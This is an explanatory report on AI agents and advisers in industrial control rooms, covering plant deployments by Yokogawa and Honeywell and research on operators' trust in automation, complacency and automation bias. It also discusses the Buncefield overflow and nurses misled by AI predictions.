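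Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, developed a reinforcement-learning method called FKDPP with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the method controlled two valves for a year at a chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials, which then kept it in routine use. Long-term use is better evidence than a short demonstration, but controlling two valves is a small part of an operator's job.

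In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Several AI agents control acid gas removal, in which a liquid called amine absorbs unwanted gases and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the liquid. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. It introduced them in three phases.

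Initial results showed 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use and about 5% lower electricity use, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Yokogawa also reports a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention", but gives no number. Even with a number, fewer interventions could mean that the process needed less attention or that operators were monitoring it less closely. The announcement does not specify the reward used to train the agents.

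The most ambitious claims concern Borouge's petrochemical complex at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. In August 2025, the company announced a proof of concept with Yokogawa for an autonomous control room there (Borouge, 2025). In January 2026, it declared a separate trial with Honeywell at the complex complete. The trial's results, from a live production environment, indicated the "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These figures are projections, and Borouge did not publish the measurements behind them.

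Honeywell (2026) presented Experion Cognition in June and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. It makes both recommendations and automated decisions, so it spans several of the four kinds. In multiple pilots, its predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. In a Honeywell article, *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Ford (2026) says that an agent at Ruwais found and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight". Ford does not report how many situations there were, how often the agent was wrong, or what the operators did meanwhile. He recommends giving AI authority in steps, with explicit rules for what it may recommend, what it may carry out, and when people or existing systems take precedence.

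Honeywell's technology chief, Suresh Venkatarayalu, has been more cautious about general-purpose models. He said customers demand 99.9999% accuracy, while frontier models "could be at 85%" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans*). Both figures are rough, but the gap between them helps explain why companies first give AI control of a narrow process.

Reactors are at an earlier stage. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that in September 2026 engineers at Purdue University changed a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. Such control does not have to involve AI, and research reactors do not generate electricity for the grid. It is a separate question whether someone far away can supervise a reactor as well as a crew on site, and the answer matters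 for the rules on remote and autonomous operation discussed under testing and regulation.

### Experience and staffing

Honeywell says Experion Cognition will increase "the operator's scope of responsibilities" and help less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. The company presents this as an answer to the retirement of long-serving staff. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) similarly describes the Port Arthur project as a way to give early-career engineers the insight of veterans.

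A wider scope can mean fewer operators. If six people each run a console and the software lets each of them cover 50% more, four could run the same plant. HSE's old worry about smaller crews applies here, because a site-wide loss of steam would upset all the units at once and each operator would have more units to handle. To test Honeywell's claim, someone would have to measure how well operators with a wider scope handle a major upset, including one the AI gets wrong.

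The claim about experience has a similar gap, because the companies have not published a comparison of novices and veterans using these products in a working plant. Past responses can help a newcomer with a familiar alarm, and Klein's favourable view of the alarm guidance suggests they do, but a veteran also knows when the usual response is wrong. Researchers have tested AI support on people running a simulated formaldehyde plant, in an experiment described under mental workload.

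Company leaders mostly deny that they want to replace people. Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, estimates that facilities such as refineries run themselves "maybe 95%" of the time, with people handling the exceptions, and says the systems have become too complex for those people to keep up with. Kapur says in *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that AI is meant to make workers more productive, and he expects systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous". This is more modest than the autonomous control room Honeywell advertised in June. Lauderdale likewise says NIVA will expand what nuclear workers can do and never replace them.

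Any savings from AI in nuclear plants may come from outside the control room. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, the founders of Nuclearn, which sells AI to the industry, say that many sites employ 700 to 800 people or more per reactor, about twice as many as early designers imagined. They blame documentation and compliance work rather than operations.

So far, the announcements from Port Arthur, Fadhili, Ruwais and the NIVA project do not mention any change in the number of operators on a shift, and they include little about the work the new systems create. Klein, who began as a pessimist and now sees a place for AI on the coker console, warned that it is "not plug-and-play" and will need people's help with a plant's daily problems.

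## How operators come to trust automation and rely on it

When an early-warning system forecasts a dip in steam pressure, the operator has to decide whether to cut steam to other equipment before knowing if the forecast is right. Trust in the system influences that decision, but so do the operator's workload, the plant's rules and the consequences of being wrong. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude that affects reliance, and most researchers now use their definition of it. Trust changes with experience, and much of what psychologists know about how it changes comes from studies of students running a simulated dairy.

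### The pasteurisation experiments

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. A pump moves raw milk from a vat through a heater, and a valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant to repeat the work in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). In this version, milk between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurised, hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. Participants control the heating by hand, and can either set the pump's flow by hand or leave the pump in automatic. Their goal is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry.

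In the experiment that Jieun Lee repeated, Muir and Moray trained six male engineering students to run the plant and then introduced errors into the pump. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, missed it by a constant amount, or missed it by a varying amount. The display of the flow was either accurate or wrong in the same two ways. Each student completed four runs with each of the nine combinations. In the replication, a constant error meant a value 10% too high, and the varying error was random, typically about 2% of the requested flow.

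After each run, the students rated the pump's competence (whether it produced the flow they asked for), predictability and dependability, among other qualities. They also rated their faith that the pump would cope with future situations and their overall trust in it. The experimenters also recorded how much milk the students pasteurised, how often they adjusted the pump by hand, and how long they left it in automatic.

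The students trusted the accurate pump most, the pump with a constant error less, and the pump with a changing error least. Errors in the display had the same effect. A constant error is easier to manage because an operator can learn to correct for it. If a pump always delivers 10% too much, the operator can set it about 9% lower to get the right flow.

Trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even an error that made no difference to the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other functions but not to a separate automatic component. The students used automation when they trusted it and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. They also checked trusted automation less often, which saves effort as long as the trust is justified.

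In Muir's study, faith was the best predictor of overall trust in the machine at first, then dependability, and later predictability. Muir had expected the reverse, with trust developing as it does between people, from predictable behaviour to faith. The finding is plausible, since a beginner has no record of the machine's behaviour to go on, but the evidence comes from six students.

When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. A further replication with 12 engineering students, half of them women, gave the same result at every stage but one. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online register of replications, records the first replication as a failure. The order in which trust develops therefore looks doubtful. The replications gave more support to the finding that faults reduce trust,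 although only display errors clearly did so. In the first replication, Lee excluded three men because they had let the plant crash. The other nine men's trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 when the display error kept changing.

### How trust falls and recovers

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant to follow trust from one trial to the next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which could be controlled manually or automatically. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked, but faults on trials 26 and 40 made it drop sharply.

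Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, an equation that predicts each value partly from the one before. In simplified form:

trust now = *a* × trust last time + *b* × output now − *c* × fault now + random variation

Output means how much milk the plant pasteurised, and the fault term is 1 if a fault occurs and 0 otherwise. The weight *a* determines how long past events affect trust. Suppose trust has settled at 8 out of 10, output stays constant, *a* is 0.6 and a fault immediately lowers trust by 3 points. Trust falls to 5, then climbs to 6.2, 6.9 and 7.4 over the next three trials. If *a* were 0.9, it would reach only 5.8 in the same time. These numbers are invented, but John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, did find that trust recovered slowly, with the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several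 trials.

Trust can partly recover even while a fault continues, according to Jieun Lee's account of the 1992 experiment. Participants had probably learned what the fault did and how to work around it. Some studies of driving automation have found that trust recovers fully after enough trouble-free use. How far it recovers seems to depend on the size of the fault, whether the fault varies, and how much the person knows about it.

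Two faults in 50 trials are too few to show much about trust in automation that is often wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore tested 75 adults on a memory task in which a computer's recommendations were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the computer's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100.

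A correct recommendation from the computer raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, while a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so one mistake cancelled the gain from about three successes. Trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led people to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 when they kept their answer and got the trial right. Trust rose most when correct advice kept people from making a mistake of their own.

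This suggests that plant operators may be too forgiving of a bad recommendation that did no harm, even though the error is as informative about the adviser's reliability as one that caused harm. But remembering pictures for half an hour is very different from running a refinery, where an operator may wait months to see an adviser handle a serious fault.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray proposed that an operator's choice between automatic and manual control depends on the difference between trust in the automation and confidence in their own manual control. Operators tend to use the automation when trust is higher and to take manual control when self-confidence is higher. An operator may therefore take manual control despite trusting the automation, or use automation they distrust because they have even less confidence in their own control.

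Two operators might both rate their trust in a level controller at 7 out of 10 but rate their own skill at controlling the level differently. The one who rates their skill at 5 leaves the controller on, while the one who rates it at 9 switches to manual control. If a fault then lowers both operators' trust to 6, neither changes mode, so someone watching the controls would not see that trust had fallen.

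John Lee tested the idea in a series of pasteurisation experiments. A time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much participants used the three automatic controllers. It also described participants' choices in another experiment with different faults. The biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. Some of the model's fit comes from these individual biases, which would have to be measured afresh for every new operator.

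The replications give weaker support. In Jieun Lee's first replication, trust had a correlation of 0.31 with time in automatic, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the version with both men and women, the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance. Participants in that version ran the pump in automatic 31% of the time when they trusted it more than themselves, and 25% of the time when they trusted themselves more. This small difference is in the direction Lee and Moray predicted.

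Habit and circumstances may explain more. Of the nine participants whose results counted in the first replication, three used only manual control and three used only automatic. Overall, the nine spent 64% of the time in automatic, compared with 12% for Muir and Moray's students three decades earlier. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become used to automation, and that the difficulty of manual control in training may have reduced the participants' confidence.

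Trust and self-confidence may also affect each other. Yang and colleagues point out that trust rose more when the computer was right and the person had been wrong, so a person's own ability influences how trust develops. Supervisors who rarely practise manual control may rely more on the automation if they lose confidence in their own skill, even though the automation has not improved.

*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared automation with human partners in two simulated process-control experiments. Trust affected how participants handed over tasks in both cases, but the effect was weaker with a human partner.

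### What trust is based on, and how well it fits

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the automation does, including how often it is right and what mistakes it makes. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. An operator might trust a pump-fault adviser because its last ten diagnoses were right (performance), because it compares the valve position with the flow (process), or because its designers built it for this kind of pump (purpose).

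An operator who trusts an adviser only because of its past performance may not expect it to fail on a new kind of fault. Ten correct diagnoses of worn pumps are little evidence of how it will handle a faulty flow meter. An operator who knows that the adviser depends on that meter has a reason to doubt its advice before it makes its first mistake. Knowing the adviser's purpose also helps, because a tool designed to save steam may give poor advice during an emergency.

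Lee and See also separate three ways in which trust can fit the automation well or badly:

- **Calibration** is how closely the level of trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads people to rely on it when they should not, and undertrust leads them to reject useful help.
- **Resolution** is how much trust changes when the automation's capability changes. If an adviser is excellent at one kind of fault and poor at another, but the operator trusts it almost equally on both, resolution is low.
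- **Specificity** is whether trust applies to a particular part of the automation and to the present moment. An operator with high specificity might trust the adviser's diagnosis but doubt its recommended action, or stop trusting the diagnosis while a technician recalibrates a sensor.

An example shows why calibration alone is not enough. Suppose an AI adviser diagnoses 98% of familiar faults correctly but only 50% of novel ones. Five faults in six are familiar. The operator alone gets 80% of both kinds right. Out of 600 faults, 500 are familiar and 100 are novel, and the results depend on when the operator follows the advice:

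| Operator's policy | Familiar faults right | Novel faults right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 490 of 500 | 50 of 100 | 540 (90%) |
| Never follow | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 | 480 (80%) |
| Follow only on familiar faults | 490 of 500 | 80 of 100 | 570 (95%) |

An operator may correctly believe that the adviser is right 90% of the time on average. Acting on that average means always following the adviser, because the operator alone is right only 80% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the operator needs good resolution, which here means trusting the adviser on familiar faults and doubting it on novel ones.

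The average rate of reliance is no better a guide, because operators with the same rate can differ in accuracy. An operator who follows the advice on all familiar faults and no novel ones follows it five times in six. Another who follows it equally often, but chooses at random when to do so, gets only about 88% right.

The best policy assumes that the operator can recognise a novel fault, which may be the hardest part. If half of the novel faults look familiar, the operator will follow the adviser on those too, and the total falls from 95% to 92.5%. The percentages also weight all mistakes equally, although one misdiagnosed runaway reaction could do more harm than a hundred misdiagnosed pump faults.

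### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. A common one, which Yang and colleagues reproduce, is a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Five items express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or underhanded, or that the user is wary of it. The other seven are positive, for example that the system is dependable or that the user can trust it. People rate how far they agree with each item, and researchers reverse the scores for the negative items before combining all the scores.

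Some items in trust questionnaires suit a control room badly. One is about whether the system is underhanded, which makes more sense for a language model than for a pump controller. Another is about whether the user is familiar with the system, but an operator may distrust a controller because they know it very well.

The choice of questionnaire also changes the result. After 40 trials, people whose adviser was right 80% of the time rated their trust at 74 out of 100 on a single scale but scored 54 on the 12-item checklist. These scores are not probabilities, so a trust score of 80 does not mean that someone is well calibrated to an 80% reliable adviser. Researchers can check calibration by asking people how often they think the adviser is right, preferably for each kind of fault separately.

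Participants' initial attitudes also affect their trust scores. Yang and colleagues asked participants beforehand how readily they trusted machines in general. For advisers of equal reliability, a score 10 points higher on that survey was associated with about 4.5 points more trust after the last trial.

The alternative is to measure behaviour, such as how long operators leave a controller in automatic, how often they accept a recommendation, or how often they check the readings behind it. Behaviour is closer to what matters for safety, but it measures trust only indirectly. A busy operator may accept advice without trusting it, and a company may require operators to keep a controller on. An operator may also accept a recommendation only because they had already reached the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues addressed this last problem by recording each person's answer before showing the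 advice, which is easy with pictures but could take up time operators need in a real upset.

### Evidence from other control rooms

Most experiments on trust in automation test students who have used it for only a few hours. Studies of railway, electricity grid and air traffic control rooms involve professionals, although their work differs from running a process plant.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched 21 British railway signallers at work. Software automatically set train routes from the timetable, and the signallers could block it or set a route themselves first. All the signallers had at least five years' experience with the system. An observer recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, and the signallers then filled in a 19-item questionnaire.

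Signallers spent an average of 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening, but individuals differed greatly even at the same workstation with similar traffic. Those who intervened less reported more trust in the software and a better understanding of how it worked, but did not rate it as more competent. This differs from the pasteurisation results, perhaps because railway software that has run for decades is reliable enough that people disagree less about its competence.

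Students in the pasteurisation experiments watched the automation more closely when they distrusted it, but the signallers who monitored most did not report less trust. They may have needed to know where the trains were whether or not they trusted the software.

The results of these comparisons are uncertain. The main one was between groups of only eight and five signallers. Balfe and colleagues also compared answers to 19 statements across three activities, and found nine significant results in 57 comparisons, when about three would be expected by chance. The study also cannot show whether understanding the software leads signallers to intervene less, or whether intervening less leads them to feel that they understand it.

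The signallers' overall trust in the software was neutral. They agreed that it worked well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it coped well with disruption. Even so, only one signaller chose not to use it in 24 observation sessions. The signallers relied on it for routine traffic and stepped in where they expected it to do badly, much like the operator in the example who follows the adviser only on familiar faults.

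Air traffic controllers also describe learning when to trust their tools. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two British operations rooms and spoke to 12 controllers about their tools, including software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool displayed for a climbing aircraft were never real. Another found a tool right about 90% of the time and had learned where to be careful with the other 10%. Procter and Rouncefield call these learned boundaries "trust contours".

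Controllers also learn a tool's strengths and limits from each other. They share tips, and different teams use the same tool in different ways. The study shows how controllers think about their tools, but does not test whether they are right about when to ignore a warning. If a team shares a mistaken belief about a tool, all its members may make the same error.

There is less evidence from electricity grids. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure operators' trust and workload when a neural network recommends how to keep the grid stable after losing a piece of equipment. The method combines questionnaires and interviews with measurements such as heart rate. The researchers tried it in a pilot with one participant, which is useful for improving an early prototype but cannot show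 how grid operators in general would respond.

### AI advisers and repeated use

Nuclear operators have little experience with AI advisers, so researchers are still borrowing from other fields. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory to find out what might influence trust in language models at nuclear plants. It sorted the papers by four factors: 21 discussed the trustworthiness of the system, nine its performance, five the operator's skill and six the perceived risk. A factor discussed in more papers is not necessarily more important.

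In some studies, people relied more on automation when the stakes were high, while in others they relied on it less. Nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of running a nuclear plant affect trust in a language model. An earlier analysis that the review cites found that people with more expertise and a better understanding of AI tended to trust it more, though higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

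Language models also make it harder for operators to calibrate their trust. An early-warning system makes one kind of prediction, so operators can gradually learn how often it is right, but a single answer from a language model may contain both accurate and inaccurate statements. Yamani and colleagues suggest giving operators a confidence level for each answer and are testing whether colour-coding helps.

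Most trials of AI advisers would miss any change in reliance over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with possible changes in people's behaviour as they get used to the algorithm.

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects. Suppose that, after three months, operators who have never had an adviser diagnose 80% of faults correctly. Those who receive it for the first time that day get 88% right. Those who have had it throughout get 84%, and those who had it until that day but have just lost it get 76%. The effects would be:

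| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never | +8 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −4 points |
| Global | Long use against never | +4 points |
| Skilling | Just lost it against never | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-day trial would find a gain of 8 points, although the lasting gain is only 4. It would also miss the skilling effect, which shows that these operators have become worse at working alone. Operators could instead gradually learn when to follow the adviser and improve their own diagnosis too.

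A trial that switches the adviser on and off at random for each fault can also give misleading results. Using the adviser on earlier faults still influences operators when it is off, so their unaided results don't show how they would perform if they had never used it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the adviser throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times.

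The paper develops this design mathematically and with simulations, and does not measure reliance in a control room. The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, but a plant's supplier may update an adviser every few months. It also assumes that one person's use of the algorithm does not affect another's decisions. Operators on the same shift talk to each other, and if they share tips, as air traffic controllers do, those without the adviser may learn from those who have it. A plant could reduce this problem by introducing the adviser to whole crews at different times, but it would need enough crews to compare.

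## When operators follow wrong advice or stop checking

Even good AI advice is sometimes wrong, and an operator who has come to rely on it may not notice. Complacency means monitoring automation less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias affects decisions, when operators let the automation's output replace their own judgement, either by following wrong advice or by assuming that all is well because no warning has come. The two overlap because an operator who has not looked at the readings has only the AI's advice to base a decision on.

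Automation bias can lead to an error of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the automation gave no prompt. With the failing feedwater pump, an operator makes this error by waiting for the early-warning system and missing the valve creeping open. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice when other evidence contradicts it. For example, the adviser wrongly identifies a failing pump when a tube has burst, and the operator starts the standby pump even though the feedwater flow is higher than normal, which a failing pump could not explain.

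An ordinary alarm system mostly exposes operators to errors of omission, while an AI adviser that names a cause and recommends an action gives them many more chances to make errors of commission.

### Why reliable automation gets less attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and traced them to attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator who is answering the phone and writing the log while supervising a reliable controller will attend to whatever seems to need it most, which is seldom the controller. Both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice does not overcome it.

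Operators can also learn to check reliable automation less. Each correct diagnosis raises their trust a little, so the next check seems less worthwhile. Skipping it saves effort and does no harm while the automation is right, which encourages them to skip more checks. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a feedback loop that continues until the automation fails.

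Checking less is sensible up to a point. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always catches a wrong diagnosis, while accepting a wrong diagnosis adds five hours of work. If the adviser is wrong once in 50 times, skipping the check adds six minutes on average, so checking saves time. If it is wrong once in 500 times, skipping the check adds only 36 seconds. But if a wrong diagnosis could cause an explosion, the check is still worthwhile at that error rate.

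An operator who checks at the recommended rate under this calculation will still sometimes miss a failure, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. Researchers need a separate standard for how much checking the task required.

Operators also have to estimate the adviser's error rate from experience, which can mislead them. An adviser that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 diagnoses in a row right.

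### The AutoCAMS experiments

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested these ideas with AutoCAMS, a microworld that simulates the life-support system of a space capsule. Automatic controllers keep the oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. The participant must then identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the repair. Two small side tasks take up some of the participant's attention. The readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, so the computer records what each person checked.

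In their first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day and passed a test on the faults. Fourteen worked without help, and the rest used one of three versions of an automated aid. The first version only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions itself once the participant approved. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had told participants that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

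Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the same fault correctly. While the aid was right, students who had it diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for those working alone. On these figures, the aid would improve overall accuracy if it were wrong less than about one time in five. That estimate treats every mistake as equally serious and is based on how people reacted to a first failure. People who had seen several would probably check more carefully.

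Before the failure, the students still opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was a reasonable way to save effort. On complex faults, however, those with the most automated aid skipped more of the laborious checks, which involved making an adjustment and watching the response.

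Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual, as if they were checking out of habit. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

All three versions of the aid misled similar numbers of people: six, seven and five out of 14. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots received wrong information about ice on their aircraft. The wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response.

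A second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated version, examined experience. Half the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The numbers who followed that final diagnosis were:

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
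| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One earlier failure made people much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make them more likely to follow it, contrary to what the feedback loop predicts. Two hours may be too short for the loop to have much effect. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that it would normally develop over months or years.

The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, then asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not report them correctly, and one knew the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway. Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower. The aid may have influenced what they saw or only what they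 remembered, and a questionnaire cannot show which. A log showing that an operator opened the right screens would not prove that they had checked the advice.

Students who had seen an early failure slowly regained their trust as the aid kept working, but they continued to check more thoroughly than the others, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0%. A trust questionnaire would not have detected this difference in checking.

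The proportion of people who follow wrong advice varies widely, from 21% in one earlier AutoCAMS study to 75% in another. The higher figure comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). Some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms during training, while others only heard that failures might occur. Experiencing the misses reduced errors of omission but not errors of commission. People seem to learn to doubt the particular function that failed, so training that exposes operators to one kind of failure may not prepare them for another.

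### The Buncefield overflow

An accident at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, shows how an error of omission can develop in a working control room. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded and injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, but the fire lasted five days. The automation was simple and involved no AI.

*Buncefield*, the official report by the regulators who investigated (the Competent Authority), describes how Tank 912 began filling with petrol at 18:50. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. At 03:05 the next morning the reading stopped rising, although petrol was still flowing in. Three high-level alarms depended on the same gauge, so none could sound.

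A separate switch should have closed the inlet valves and sounded a final alarm. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the company that installed the switch left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was only meant to prevent tampering. The switch did not work, and by 05:37 the tank was overflowing. The explosion came soon after 06:00.

The control room operators at Buncefield, who were called supervisors, "worked to alarms", meaning they let a tank fill until an alarm sounded and then acted. On the night of the explosion, no alarm sounded. The supervisor on duty did not realise for two and a half hours that the tank might overflow, which fits the definition of an error of omission.

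The supervisors relied on the gauge system because they had little else to use in the control room. Too much trust is a poor explanation, since at least some of them distrusted the system. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle again. One had asked for a backup switch because the gauge system was becoming unreliable. The supervisors had also brought in a small alarm clock, which they sometimes used as a reminder that a tank was nearly full.

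A supervisor would also have found it hard to notice the stuck reading. The system had one screen, which could fully show only one tank at a time, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. Staff elsewhere controlled the pipeline that was filling the tank, and the supervisors could not see its flow rate. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. If the whole flow was going into Tank 912, then even at the lower rate about 1.4 million litres would have entered while the reading stood still, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity of 6 million litres. Anyone who could see the flow next to the level would have had a strong reason to doubt the gauge.

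The investigators found evidence that the supervisors were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank. The handover form covered only one of the three pipelines, and not the one that was filling Tank 912. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts without fixed breaks, and with overtime they sometimes worked 84 hours a week. The depot was handling four times as much fuel as in its early days. Several supervisors did not know that the emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected.

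The software could have helped more. Later versions could sound an alarm when the tank level did not match the filling data. According to the European Union's Joint Research Centre, the installed version already had a function that compared a tank's intended movement with its actual movement. Apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912, and the operators were not using it as intended.

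The Competent Authority attributes the accident mainly to management. Supervisors did not log the gauge failures consistently, so the operations manager did not know how often it stuck, and the maintenance contractor never asked why it received so many calls. The site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, but the switch was often out of action, which increased reliance on the gauge. HSE's *Buncefield response* records convictions against five companies, with almost £10 million in fines and costs. The judge criticised the companies' "more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety", which is a different failing from a tired supervisor checking a screen too rarely.

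### Nurses with misleading predictions

Medical studies have tested wrong advice from recent AI tools more directly. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always had the patient's data, and sometimes also had an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

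The most accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most misleading ones reduced it by over 100%. The researchers' article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), puts the improvement at 53% to 67% and the decline at 96% to 120%.

Performance can drop by more than 100% because here it means how well participants told emergencies from other cases. In an invented example, participants without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100% drop closes it, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% drop reverses it, so participants worry more about the non-emergency patients.

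Without AI, nurses easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, but they got those same cases wrong when they saw its misleading predictions. Nurses using the algorithm therefore did worse than nurses alone, although the nurses and the algorithm each had strengths that the other lacked. The highlighted data did little to counteract a wrong prediction, which casts doubt on whether explanations will protect users.

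These percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they do not show whether the tool helps on average. The researchers argue against judging the tool by an average, which can hide a few disastrous cases.

### What may not carry over to plant crews

Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff respond. All of them judged records, so they could not examine the patient or try a treatment and watch the result. A control room operator can send someone to look at a pump, or open a valve and see whether the flow changes. The participants also saw only ten cases, too few to show how reliance changes over years of use.

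Some evidence suggests that professionals doing familiar work are harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the other studies used online workers who had little reason to examine the advice.

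Professionals also follow wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, perhaps because there were too few cases to detect a change, but it seemed to make the errors more severe. A plant upset would put operators under similar pressure. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites controlled studies in which clinicians abandoned a correct answer after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. These rates are far below the 43% in the first AutoCAMS experiment, but they are not calculated only from cases where the advice was wrong.

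Working in a crew may offer less protection than it seems to. Stein reports experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. Intending to resist a false alert may not help much either. In a simulator, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, even though they said they would not. Feeling personally accountable did reduce both missed problems and wrongly followed advice, whereas merely following procedure gave less protection.

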